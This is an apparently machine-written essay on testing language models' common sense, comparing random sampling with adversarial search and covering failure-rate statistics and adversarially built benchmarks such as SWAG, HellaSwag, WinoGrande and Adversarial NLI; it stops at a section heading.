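# Searching for Counterexamples and Sampling at Random as Tests of a Language Model's Common Sense

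## What it means to test a model of the everyday world

Common sense consists largely of predictions. People expect a cup at the edge of a table to fall if someone bumps it, and they expect a person who left the room before the cup was moved to look for it in its old place. They make such predictions even about rooms, cups and people they have never seen before. Cognitive scientists explain this by supposing that each person has a world model, which is whatever in a person or machine produces predictions about how situations will unfold. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cook in a familiar kitchen. The cook uses the same knowledge of the kitchen to judge from the steam how much longer a covered pot needs, to notice that the knives have moved to another drawer, and to plan a set of recipes.

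A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue a passage by training on very large amounts of text. It can therefore answer questions, including ones about cups and kitchens. To find out how good its world model is, researchers can draw questions at random and report the share it answers correctly. They can also search for questions it gets wrong. What either method can establish depends on what kind of ability common sense is. Cognitive science offers two classic proposals, one for common sense about objects and one for common sense about people. Both describe a generative model, which represents how causes produce effects. Someone with such a model can run it forward to predict what will happen, or work backward from what happened to its likely causes.

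### Predicting objects by simulation

Intuitive physics means everyday expectations about how objects behave, including support, containment, spilling and falling. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that it works much like the physics engine of a video game. In their account, the mind forms a rough three-dimensional picture of the objects and their weights, then moves the scene forward in short steps by simple mechanical rules. Because people can't see exactly where everything is, the mind does this several times, with slightly different starting positions and small random pushes. If a tower of blocks collapses in most of the runs, the person judges that it will fall.

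In their first experiment, 13 people judged 60 towers of ten blocks each. The simulation's predictions correlated with the average human judgment at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. An exact physics calculation, with no uncertainty about positions or forces, reached only 0.64. The spread of people's answers suggested that they mentally simulated each tower about three to seven times before deciding.

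The stronger evidence is that the same engine predicted people's answers to different questions. It predicted the direction in which people thought a tower would fall, to within 45 degrees for 89% of towers, and which blocks they expected to drop off a table after a bump. Formulas that used only visible features, such as the height of the stack, consistently did worse. The 2013 model covered only rigid objects, but *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* applies the approach to pouring and splashing. A good fit to human answers doesn't prove that people simulate. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* raises the alternative that people reason from rules, which could do about as well if the core rules hold across a wide variety of scenes, so the knowledge has to be general on either account.

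### Predicting people by planning in reverse

Folk psychology, or theory of mind, covers everyday expectations about what others see, believe, want and will do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, started from the assumption that people take fairly efficient routes to what they want. Given a goal and some surroundings, this assumption predicts actions. An observer usually has the opposite problem, seeing the actions and wondering about the goal, and Bayes' rule turns the prediction round:

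P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

In words, a goal is probable to the extent that it was plausible beforehand and would have made the observed actions likely.

The experimenters showed people a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals and a wall in the way. When the wall had a gap and the dot went round it anyway, people thought one of the goals behind the wall less likely, because a dot heading there would have gone straight through. They did not draw this conclusion from the same path when the wall was solid. The best planning model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, but a crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward reached 0.96. The rule and the planning models gave similar answers on most paths, and clearly differed only on a small class of paths designed to separate them.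 In a later experiment, people had to predict a new route from earlier ones. A planning model that allowed for stops along the way scored 0.96, while the crude rule and the previously best planning model both fell to 0.54. Two quite different mechanisms can therefore give nearly the same results on average but different results on chosen cases.

These models assumed that the agent sees everything, so they could not represent a person with false beliefs about the world. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added perception and belief. In their example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers infer that the student wanted Mexican food most and wrongly believed that a Mexican truck was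 behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

### A cup on a tray

The tests in later sections use written scenarios. Each scenario is a description of a situation with a question about what happens or what someone thinks.

Paul, a waiter, is carrying a tray of heavy plates. A paper cup full of tea stands among them, its lid resting loosely on top. A colleague has told Paul that the cup is empty. Paul tilts the tray steeply to get it through a narrow doorway. What happens to the tea, and what did Paul expect?

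The tea spills, and Paul didn't expect it to. If the lid were pressed down firmly, the tea would stay in the cup. If the tea were frozen, the lid would hardly matter. If Paul had lifted the lid and looked inside before setting off, the tilt would be puzzling, and we might suspect that he was careless or wanted to make a mess. Twenty details with two settings each give more than a million versions of the story, and the question can change too, for instance to what the colleague thinks Paul will do.

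No list of items can therefore cover the whole ability, and a model can pass a fixed list for the wrong reasons. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) draws a comparison with the mirror test, which a child passes by touching its own forehead after seeing a red dot there in the mirror. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, but nobody would conclude from its passing the test that the robot recognises itself.

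A test's scenario space is the set of all scenarios it could use, which here means every version of the tray story with every question about it. The test distribution sets how likely each scenario is to come up in a random draw. Warrier and colleagues include both in the formal definition of their test, as a space of possible queries with a probability distribution over it. For the tray story, one distribution might make every version equally likely, and another might follow what happens in restaurants, where loose lids are common and frozen tea is rare. Random sampling draws scenarios from the test distribution without regard to how the model answers. In adversarial search, the tester uses the model's answers to choose or alter scenarios in order to find failures. If the model handles the loose lid but fails once Paul has looked inside the cup, the tester will next vary what Paul saw.

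A counterexample is a valid scenario that has an answer people accept as right and that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model fails whenever a character hears a false report and later sees the truth, because it keeps answering according to the report. The tray stories with this pattern then belong to one failure region, a set of related scenarios on which the model fails for the same reason. Stories about wrapped presents or parked cars may also belong to it. Prevalence is the share of scenarios, under a stated test distribution, on which the model fails. If the pattern appears in one of every 200 scenarios and the model fails nowhere else, the prevalence is 0.5%. A tester who writes the pattern into half of all scenarios will get 50% from the same model, so a prevalence figure means little unless the test distribution is known.

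A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so it also matters what counts as failure. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gave eight models 100 short common-sense puzzles, each ten times. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right in 80.3% of runs, but it was right all ten times on only 74.0% of the questions. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes poor performance from performance that looks adequate but turns out to be unstable.

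### When a wrong answer counts

A counterexample has to meet two conditions. A search that keeps whatever the model gets wrong will easily collect items that meet neither. The first condition is that the scenario must be possible. If Paul turns the tray upside down and the cup stays standing on it with nothing to hold it, the story could not happen, and a strange answer to it reveals little about how well the model predicts everyday events.

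People must also agree on the answer. If the heavy plates are taken off Paul's tray, some readers will object that Paul would feel the weight of the tea, whatever the colleague said, while others will say that Paul trusts the colleague. A model that sides with either group has made no clear mistake. A tester can't always use the physical facts to settle the matter, either. One tower in the experiment by Battaglia and colleagues was so delicately balanced that it stood up under exact physics, yet people rated it among the least stable in the set. A language model that predicted a fall would be wrong about the tower but would share people's expectations, so the tower is useless as a counterexample in a test of common sense. The experimenters note, however, that such cases may be rare in natural scenes.

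Testers often rely on their own judgment here. Tang required every puzzle to be trivially easy for people and to have one objectively right answer, but had no formal human baseline to confirm this. Hu and colleagues worry that adversarial items may require general reasoning beyond the ability being tested, which can happen even when people agree on the answer. If the tray story had nine waiters and fourteen cups, people with pencil and paper would still agree on who believes what. But a model that gets it wrong may have failed to keep track of the cups, even if it can reason about beliefs.

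### How often, where and why

A test can show how often a model fails, where it fails, or why. Random sampling estimates how often, with a precision that depends on the number of draws. It is poor at locating failures confined to a small set of scenarios, because few draws will reach them. Search can find those scenarios, but because the tester selects them for their wrong answers, the share of failures among them does not estimate how often the model fails overall. According to Song and colleagues, research on reasoning failures typically begins with simple tests that expose a glaring error, then moves on to larger systematic evaluations. This order locates failures before measuring how common they are.

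Neither method by itself explains a failure. A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks some piece of knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and fails to use it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from linguistics. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the verb, whereas one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin doesn't know the language. Similarly, infants know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, but poor motor control makes them drop their toys as if they didn't.

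Suppose a language model answers that Paul expected the tea to spill. The model may be unable to account for people acting on what they believe. Or it may handle false beliefs well enough in other stories but have based this answer only on the fact that the cup was full. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) describes errors of this sort, in which the weaker models it covers tend to use information without checking whether the character could know it. Both explanations fit that description, so choosing between them requires a further experiment.

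A tester can supply the missing knowledge and ask again. *KLEAR* (2026) reports doing this with Korean benchmark questions. On the questions that demanded the most application, eight models given the relevant knowledge still scored only between 62.7% and 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised scores by another 2.9 to 15.3 points. Many of the remaining errors therefore seem to come from failing to apply the knowledge. The subject matter is far from cups and trays, but a tester could do the same in the example about Paul by adding a sentence that says people act on what they believe.

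Another option is to look inside the model. In one *BrainBench* puzzle, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must decide whether its owner should walk or sail there. The owner should sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. Tang asserts that models which fail on such puzzles have the relevant knowledge but do not activate it, though he did not test this. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested it in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, using 100 scenarios that each contain a tempting cue and an unstated requirement. They paired every scenario with a version in which the requirement no longer holds, as if the boat's owner only wanted to ask about prices. Seven of 14 models were 13 to 29 points less accurate on the altered versions because they kept giving the cautious answer. Some of their correct answers on the originals probably also came from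 caution alone.

Li and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations of two models whose internal workings can be inspected. Activations are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. The classifier was 94.5% accurate at detecting whether the requirement held in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% accurate in GPT-OSS-20B. They also copied activations from a prompt that stated the requirement outright into a run on the original prompt. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by roughly 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that such failures are "a routing problem, not a knowledge problem".

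That reading seems fair for Qwen3-14B, since the copied activations clearly influenced the answer. GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. The model may contain the information without using it, as the conclusion states. But the two versions of each scenario also differ in wording, and the classifier may have detected traces of the wording that are unrelated to how the model interprets the requirement.

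## How much a random sample of scenarios can show

Suppose a language model fails on a share p of the scenarios in some test distribution, and a tester draws n scenarios at random. Each draw misses the failures with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model fails on one scenario in a thousand, a random sample of 500 scenarios has only about a 39% chance of including a failure. A sample of 1,000 contains one failure on average, but 37% of samples that size contain none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, the tester needs about 3,000 draws. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the figure as 2,995. The paper is about safety testing, where a failure is a harmful answer, but the same arithmetic applies to common-sense errors. For the same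 95% chance, the tester needs 299 draws if the model fails once in a hundred scenarios, and nearly 30,000 if it fails once in ten thousand.

Running a model on 3,000 short questions takes little compute, but writing 3,000 scenarios with answers that people accept takes a lot of work. In other fields, even running enough tests can be impractical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stay on their feet. A typical one fell once in 110,000 attempts. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, random testing would have taken more than 300,000 attempts, more than the humanoid had needed for its training.

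### When every answer is right

Suppose the tester draws 500 scenarios and the model gets all of them right. The failure rate may still be above zero, but the result limits how high it is likely to be. Setting the chance of no failures in n draws, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 500 draws, it puts the failure rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 0.6% or more, at most one sample in twenty would contain no failures. The probability that the rate is below 0.6% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the various rates were beforehand.

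Medical researchers use the rule for trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this use, but warns that seeing no side effects doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

A clean result is strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur compares pairs of possible failure rates, one twice the other, for a test of 520 items. A clean result is about 14 times less probable at a failure rate of 1% than at 0.5%. But it is 0.77 times as probable at 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly helps to decide between those two rates.

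All these figures assume independent draws, but test items are often variations of one another. The 500 tray stories might consist of 50 plots in ten versions each, with different names and cups. The model will tend to succeed or fail on versions of the same plot together. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per plot and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 500 stories are then worth roughly 263 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.1%. Asking the model the same question five times doesn't produce five independent scenarios either.

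Comparing two models takes even larger samples. Suppose one model fails on 1% of scenarios and another on 0.5%. A tester needs about 3,700 randomly drawn scenarios for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

### A space of a million scenarios

A search may need far fewer queries than random sampling, but only if the model's right answers give some hint of where the wrong ones are. Suppose a version of the tray story has six features: the drink, the lid, the tilt of the tray, the other things on it, what the colleague told Paul, and what Paul saw. Each feature has ten possible values, which makes a million scenarios. The model fails exactly when the lid is loose, the colleague said that the cup was empty, and Paul then looked inside, whatever the values of the other three features. One scenario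 in 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) has this combination, so if all scenarios are equally likely, the prevalence of failures is 0.1%, and random sampling takes 1,000 draws on average to find one.

Suppose, however, that each of the three values makes the model a little less confident of the right answer. The tester starts from any scenario and tries the other nine lids. If the lid wasn't already loose, making it loose lowers the model's confidence, so the tester keeps that change and moves on to the next feature. Trying nine alternatives for each of six features takes 54 queries, or 55 with the starting scenario. By then all three values are in place and the model has failed. The search will often end sooner, because the tester can stop at the first wrong answer.

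If the model is equally confident everywhere outside the failure region, its right answers don't help the tester choose the next query. Changing one feature at a time then finds a failure only if the starting scenario already has at least two of the three necessary values, as 2.8% of scenarios do. Fifty-five random draws do better, succeeding 5.4% of the time, because the 55 scenarios in the step-by-step search are near copies of one another. Better planning can't help much, because each query tests only one combination of the three features that matter. A tester who knew which features these were and never repeated a combination would still need about 500 queries on average. Without that knowledge, the tester should expect to need about 1,000, the same as with random sampling.

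Böhme (2023) describes the same contrast in fuzzing, a method of testing software in which one program generates inputs for another to try to make it crash. In the example, a small program crashes only on the four characters "bad!". A fuzzer that generates inputs purely at random needs about four billion attempts on average to find them. But each correct character leads the program into a new part of its code, and a fuzzer that detects this and builds on the successful input needs only about 10,000 attempts.

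For a language model, the closest equivalent is the probability it assigns to the right answer. Many testers can't see that probability. They can estimate it by asking each question repeatedly, but with 20 repetitions the 55 scenarios become 1,100 queries, and the search loses its advantage over random sampling. The probability may also fall for reasons unrelated to the failure region, such as an unusual word, and steer the search in the wrong direction.

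### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

In the toy space, a search that stops at its first failure needs at most 55 queries, so at least 1.8% of the scenarios it tries fail. If the tester then keeps the three decisive values fixed and varies the other features, every further scenario fails too, and the share of failures among the scenarios tried climbs towards 100%, while the prevalence in the whole space stays at 0.1%.

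In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for situations where models of robot tasks and games predict badly. Their search outperformed random search in their main test, but they write that "validity does not imply prevalence", and they don't use the failures they found to estimate how often the models fail.

A tester can still get a prevalence from a sample that favours failures, provided that the sample is random and the tester knows by how much it favours them. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under the test distribution, and q(x) its probability under the distribution that the tester actually draws from. Let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

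prevalence ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

This is importance weighting. If the tester has made a scenario 500 times more likely than it is under the test distribution, a failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose the tester has found the combination with the loose lid and tosses a coin before each draw. The tester draws a scenario with that combination on heads and draws from the whole space on tails. Of 200 scenarios, about 100 have the combination and make the model fail, so the raw failure rate is 50%. But the coin toss made each of those scenarios about 500 times more likely to be drawn, so each failure counts as only 1/500 of a failure. The 100 failures therefore add up to 0.2, and dividing by 200 gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%.

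The weights can't correct for failures on scenarios that the tester has no chance of drawing. Suppose the model fails on another 0.2% of scenarios, which nobody has noticed, so that the true prevalence is 0.3%. A tester who drew only scenarios with the known combination would keep getting 0.1%. Drawing from the whole space on tails helps somewhat, but 100 such draws miss the unknown failures 82% of the time, and the estimate is then still 0.1%. If one draw does find an unknown failure, it counts double, because the tester draws from the whole space only half the time, and the estimate jumps to 1.1%. Over many repetitions the estimates average 0.3%, but a tester who runs the test once will probably get 0.1% and have no reason to doubt it.

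Uesato and colleagues applied importance weighting, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events, to learned agents. They trained a predictor on earlier versions of each agent, which had failed more often, and used it to choose which situations to sample more often. They could then estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 15,000 attempts, whereas random sampling took 510,000. They note that estimating the rate requires locating every region where the agent fails, while finding a failure requires locating only one. The method also depends on the final agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions.

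Kim, Gu and colleagues used the technique on language models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). Their scenario space consisted of math word problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and their test distribution made every version equally likely. They scored the majority answer from several runs to filter out occasional slips. The remaining failures were often highly concentrated. For example, in a problem about a juggler, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue.

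Their method starts with uniform draws, then shifts towards the values that appeared in failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate, but for every other combination of model and problem the reduction was at most about 17-fold. It saved almost no queries on one problem where Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 2.59% of the time and the errors were more evenly spread. The method also relies on chance to find its first failures, because a round of draws without any leaves the distribution unchanged. In the toy space, an opening round of 500 draws would have a 61% chance of finding no failures.

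### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A random sample also contains some information about what it has missed. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good were breaking German naval codes and wanted to know how likely it was that the next message would use a key they had never met. Their estimate, now known as Good–Turing, is simply

P(next draw is of an unseen kind) ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of draws and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

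Say a tester draws 2,000 scenarios, finds that the model fails on 40 of them, and sorts the failures by cause. Twenty involve a character who hears a false report and later sees the truth, nine involve loose lids, five involve frozen liquids, and the remaining six each have their own cause. So f₁ is 6, and the chance that the next scenario reveals a new kind of failure is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. Since the model fails on 2% of scenarios overall, about 15% of its failures belong to kinds the tester hasn't seen yet. The tester can't tell from this estimate whether there are two such kinds that are moderately rare or a hundred that are very rare.

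Exactly six of the 2,000 scenarios show a failure whose cause appears in none of the others. The estimate works because, if all the draws come from the same distribution, the next scenario should have about the same chance, 6 in 2,000, of showing a new kind of failure. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the estimate in a simulation of the wartime problem. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, which gives a probability of 0.401 that the next message has a new key. Among 1,000 more simulated messages, the share with a key from outside the original sample was 0.412.

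The estimate depends heavily on how the tester sorts failures into kinds. A tester who put all 40 failures under "mistakes about everyday life" would conclude that no unseen kinds remained, while one who gave each failure its own category would conclude that every future failure would be of a new kind. If a sample contains no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, and the rule of three is a better guide.

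The estimate can also fail when one test reveals several kinds at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose hundredth test enters a long, rarely used stretch of code. The number of code elements seen only once rises from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain such elements, and get 3 out of 100. Likewise, a long story with five questions should count once, even if it exposes several new kinds of failure.

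The estimate is unreliable when a tester applies it to the results of an adaptive search. Suppose the tester in the example follows up the most common failure with 200 variations, all of which the model gets wrong. There are now 240 failures, and six are still the only ones of their kind. The estimated share of failures belonging to unseen kinds drops from 15% to 2.5%, although the tester has learned nothing about the rest of the space. A search that moves on to something different after each failure can raise the estimate instead.

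Fuzzing researchers have studied this problem. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compared a tester to an ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. In the first experiments, Good–Turing and related estimates were reasonably accurate, even for a fuzzer that adapted to what it found. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates designed for random testing were systematically and substantially too low for adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who used them to decide when to stop might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than they suggest. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) explains that this bias arises because each discovery changes which inputs the fuzzer tries next, so the draws are neither independent nor from a single distribution.

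Special corrections exist for fuzzers, but a tester of language models can more simply keep a random sample separate from the search and apply Good–Turing only to that sample.

### Which scenarios are everyday ones?

The main objection to random sampling is that everyday scenarios have no agreed test distribution. A factory can sample the bolts it made last week, but there is no comparable stock of situations involving cups, trays and waiters. Every result so far has depended on assuming a distribution.

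The choice of distribution can matter a great deal. The failure in the toy space has a prevalence of 0.1% if all scenarios are equally likely. In a restaurant where half of the cups have loose lids, colleagues wrongly report one cup in ten as empty, and waiters look inside one cup in five, the same model fails on 1% of situations, assuming these three factors are independent. In a restaurant that uses only tight lids, it never fails in this way. Kaur states that, in general, a sample with no failures from one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another unless we know something about how the two are related, because the failures may occur in scenarios that the sample rarely includes.

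The objection is correct that no single number measures how often a model lacks common sense, but a failure rate is still informative if the tester states which distribution the scenarios were drawn from. Someone who prefers a different distribution can convert the results with the p/q weights, as long as the original sample covers the relevant scenarios. The results of a test made up of whatever scenarios came to mind can't be converted this way, because nobody can write down the distribution those scenarios came from.

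One option is to sample from records of actual use. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from a large archive of chatbot conversations. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so results on them can't be assumed to carry over to ordinary use. Kaur also notes that such an archive covers ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. It may also leave out much of what matters for common sense. People seldom ask a chatbot whether tea will spill, because they already know. The model's predictions about spills matter when it plans a party or directs a robot, and a log of questions may contain few such cases.

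The other choice is a stratified sample. The tester divides the space into strata, such as containment, support and false belief, draws at random within each, and reports the results separately. Suppose the model fails on 0.2% of containment scenarios, 1% of support scenarios and 4% of false-belief scenarios. With equal weights, the overall failure rate is 1.7%. If containment makes up 60% of the situations someone cares about, support 30% and false belief 10%, the overall rate is 0.8%. Readers can use their own weights, but they still have to accept the tester's way of drawing scenarios within each stratum. Separate results also need larger samples. If a tester spreads 500 draws evenly over ten strata, each gets 50, and a stratum with no failures in its sample could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%.

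## People and filters working against a live model, from Adversarial NLI to AFLite

Random sampling and adversarial search both need scenarios whose answers a model can't guess from the wording. By 2018, researchers knew that such scenarios were hard to write in large numbers, because people who write many test questions fall into habits. Their wrong answers may be longer than the right ones, or contain "not" more often. A model trained on these questions can learn to answer from such unintended clues, which researchers call annotation artifacts, and ignore the situation described.

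Over the next four years, researchers tried two kinds of adversarial search as a remedy. In one, a program discards items that a model answers too easily. In the other, people write questions and a model answers each one immediately. In both, the adversary model is the one whose errors determine which items stay in the test, and the target model is the one later tested on them. The score depends heavily on whether the two are the same model.

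### Replacing easy wrong answers

Adversarial filtering began with *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), which turned pairs of consecutive video captions into multiple-choice questions. In one question, a woman on stage sits down at a piano, and the model has to choose what she does next. The right ending, in which she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, comes from the second caption.

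A small language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question. The researchers split the questions at random into two parts, trained simple classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and tested them on the other. When the classifiers easily spotted a generated ending, the program replaced it with one more likely to fool them. It repeated this with new splits until the classifiers did little better than guessing. People then checked the questions. Humans answered 88% correctly, while the models of the time stayed below 60%.

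BERT, a language model that Google released a few months later, reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, where guessing would give 25%. When they restored the context but shuffled the words within each ending, it lost less than ten points. BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of the small language model rather than to predict what would happen next. Filtering again with BERT as the adversary didn't solve this, because BERT's accuracy on the old endings never fell below about 75%.

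The researchers therefore generated new endings with GPT, a stronger model from OpenAI, and kept BERT as the adversary. They also added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. On the resulting 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. Every other model they tried did worse than BERT, so the questions were hard for other models as well as the adversary.

People at first chose the right ending for the video captions only 60% of the time, partly because the filter had kept generated endings that were quite plausible. Paid online crowd workers rated the endings over several rounds, and the researchers replaced the realistic generated ones until human accuracy reached 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, which suggests that some of its earlier errors had been reasonable answers.

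### Deleting easy questions

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues developed it in *WinoGrande* (2019) for questions modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge. In the best-known example from that test, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

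Crowd workers wrote 77,000 questions in such pairs, and 53,000 passed a check by three other people. The filter then worked in five steps:

1. Train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and discard those 6,000.
2. Use RoBERTa to convert each remaining question into a list of numbers that represents its text.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to pick the right option from these numbers alone. Test each classifier on the questions it hasn't seen.
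4. Score every question by the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 75%, and return to step 3. Stop when fewer than 500 reach that score.

This left 12,282 questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test portion and people 94.0%.

One of the questions AFLite deleted is about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A model can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" with the positive word "loved". AFLite kept a question that asks whether Robert, who woke up at nine, or Samuel, who woke up at six, had less time to get ready for school. Sakaguchi and colleagues regard the monkey question as flawed because of the matching words. But people also know that animals play with what they find exciting, and a reader who uses this knowledge isn't cheating.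 AFLite measures only how predictable an answer is, so it can't distinguish a question with a giveaway from one that is simply easy.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), after testing AFLite on other datasets. One was SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Filtering reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random subset the same size as the filtered training set reduced it only to 88.3%, so the loss of data explains little of the drop. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

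There is good evidence that AFLite also removes some real shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues trained one copy of RoBERTa on all of SNLI and another on a filtered third of it. They then evaluated both on HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that judge sentences by their shared words. On one type of question, the copy trained on the filtered third scored 46.3%, and the copy trained on all the data scored 28.2%.

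### Writers against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people search for counterexamples. Their method, which researchers now call dynamic adversarial data collection, uses the same task as SNLI but with longer passages.

A writer receives a passage and a target answer: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The writer composes a statement about the passage to fit that answer and immediately sees the probability the model assigns to each answer. If the model is right, the writer tries another statement, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model is wrong, the writer suggests a reason for the error, and two other people check the answer. A third person breaks ties, and the researchers discard the statement if the disagreement persists. At the end of the round, they train a new model on the collected examples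 and older data. The next round uses this model and new passages.

In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch during a match and the crowd chants its name. The writer stated that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is definitely correct, since people don't chant a name unless they think they know it, but the model answered "neither". The writer suspected the word "believed" made the statement look uncertain. As in the food-truck story, the reader has to infer a belief from an action.

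Nie and colleagues ran three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models with more training |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Apparent error rate | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
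| Error rate after checking | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Adversary's test score | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Score of RoBERTa trained on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

In the second and third rounds, other people confirmed the writer's answer in only about half of the cases where the model's answer differed from it. Without these checks, the search would have reported about twice as many errors.

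The confirmed error rate more than halved after the first round, but retraining may not be the main reason, because the researchers also switched from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa. Between the second and third rounds, which both used RoBERTa, the rate on Wikipedia passages fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

The test sets contain only confirmed failures, which is why BERT scored zero on the first. In the later rounds, each writer faced a model picked at random from several, so those models got some items right but still scored well below the 33% expected from guessing. An expert sorted 500 examples from each round by the kind of reasoning they required. On average, 58% depended on outside knowledge or additional facts, and in the first round 38% involved numbers, often dates and ages. The expert found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or doubtful. But a version of RoBERTa that saw only the statements scored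 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two rounds, nearly matching the full model. Nie and colleagues conclude that these items were so hard that reading the passage barely helped.

*CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to common sense. University students, most of them in computer science, wrote questions in SWAG's format and immediately saw BERT's answers. They earned extra course credit for each valid question that BERT got wrong, and the same amount again if BERT still got it wrong after training on other students' questions. The second reward discouraged them from reusing a trick that BERT could quickly learn. In one question, a woman walks two dogs and carries a cat to her car, and the right ending is that she puts all three animals in the back seat.

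The researchers removed flawed submissions and kept 2,801 of 4,149 questions, including those that BERT had answered correctly. A low score on CODAH therefore means more than a zero in Adversarial NLI, because CODAH doesn't consist only of questions the model failed. People answered 95.3% correctly. A larger version of BERT scored 69.5% after training on both SWAG and CODAH. It did worst on questions that involve quantities, scoring 58.2% compared with 97.6% for people.

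Part of BERT's difficulty with CODAH came from the small number of training questions. When Chen and colleagues trained it on an equally small part of SWAG, it scored 75.2% on SWAG, compared with 67.5% on CODAH when trained on CODAH alone. For GPT the difference was only about one point.

### A platform for permanent search

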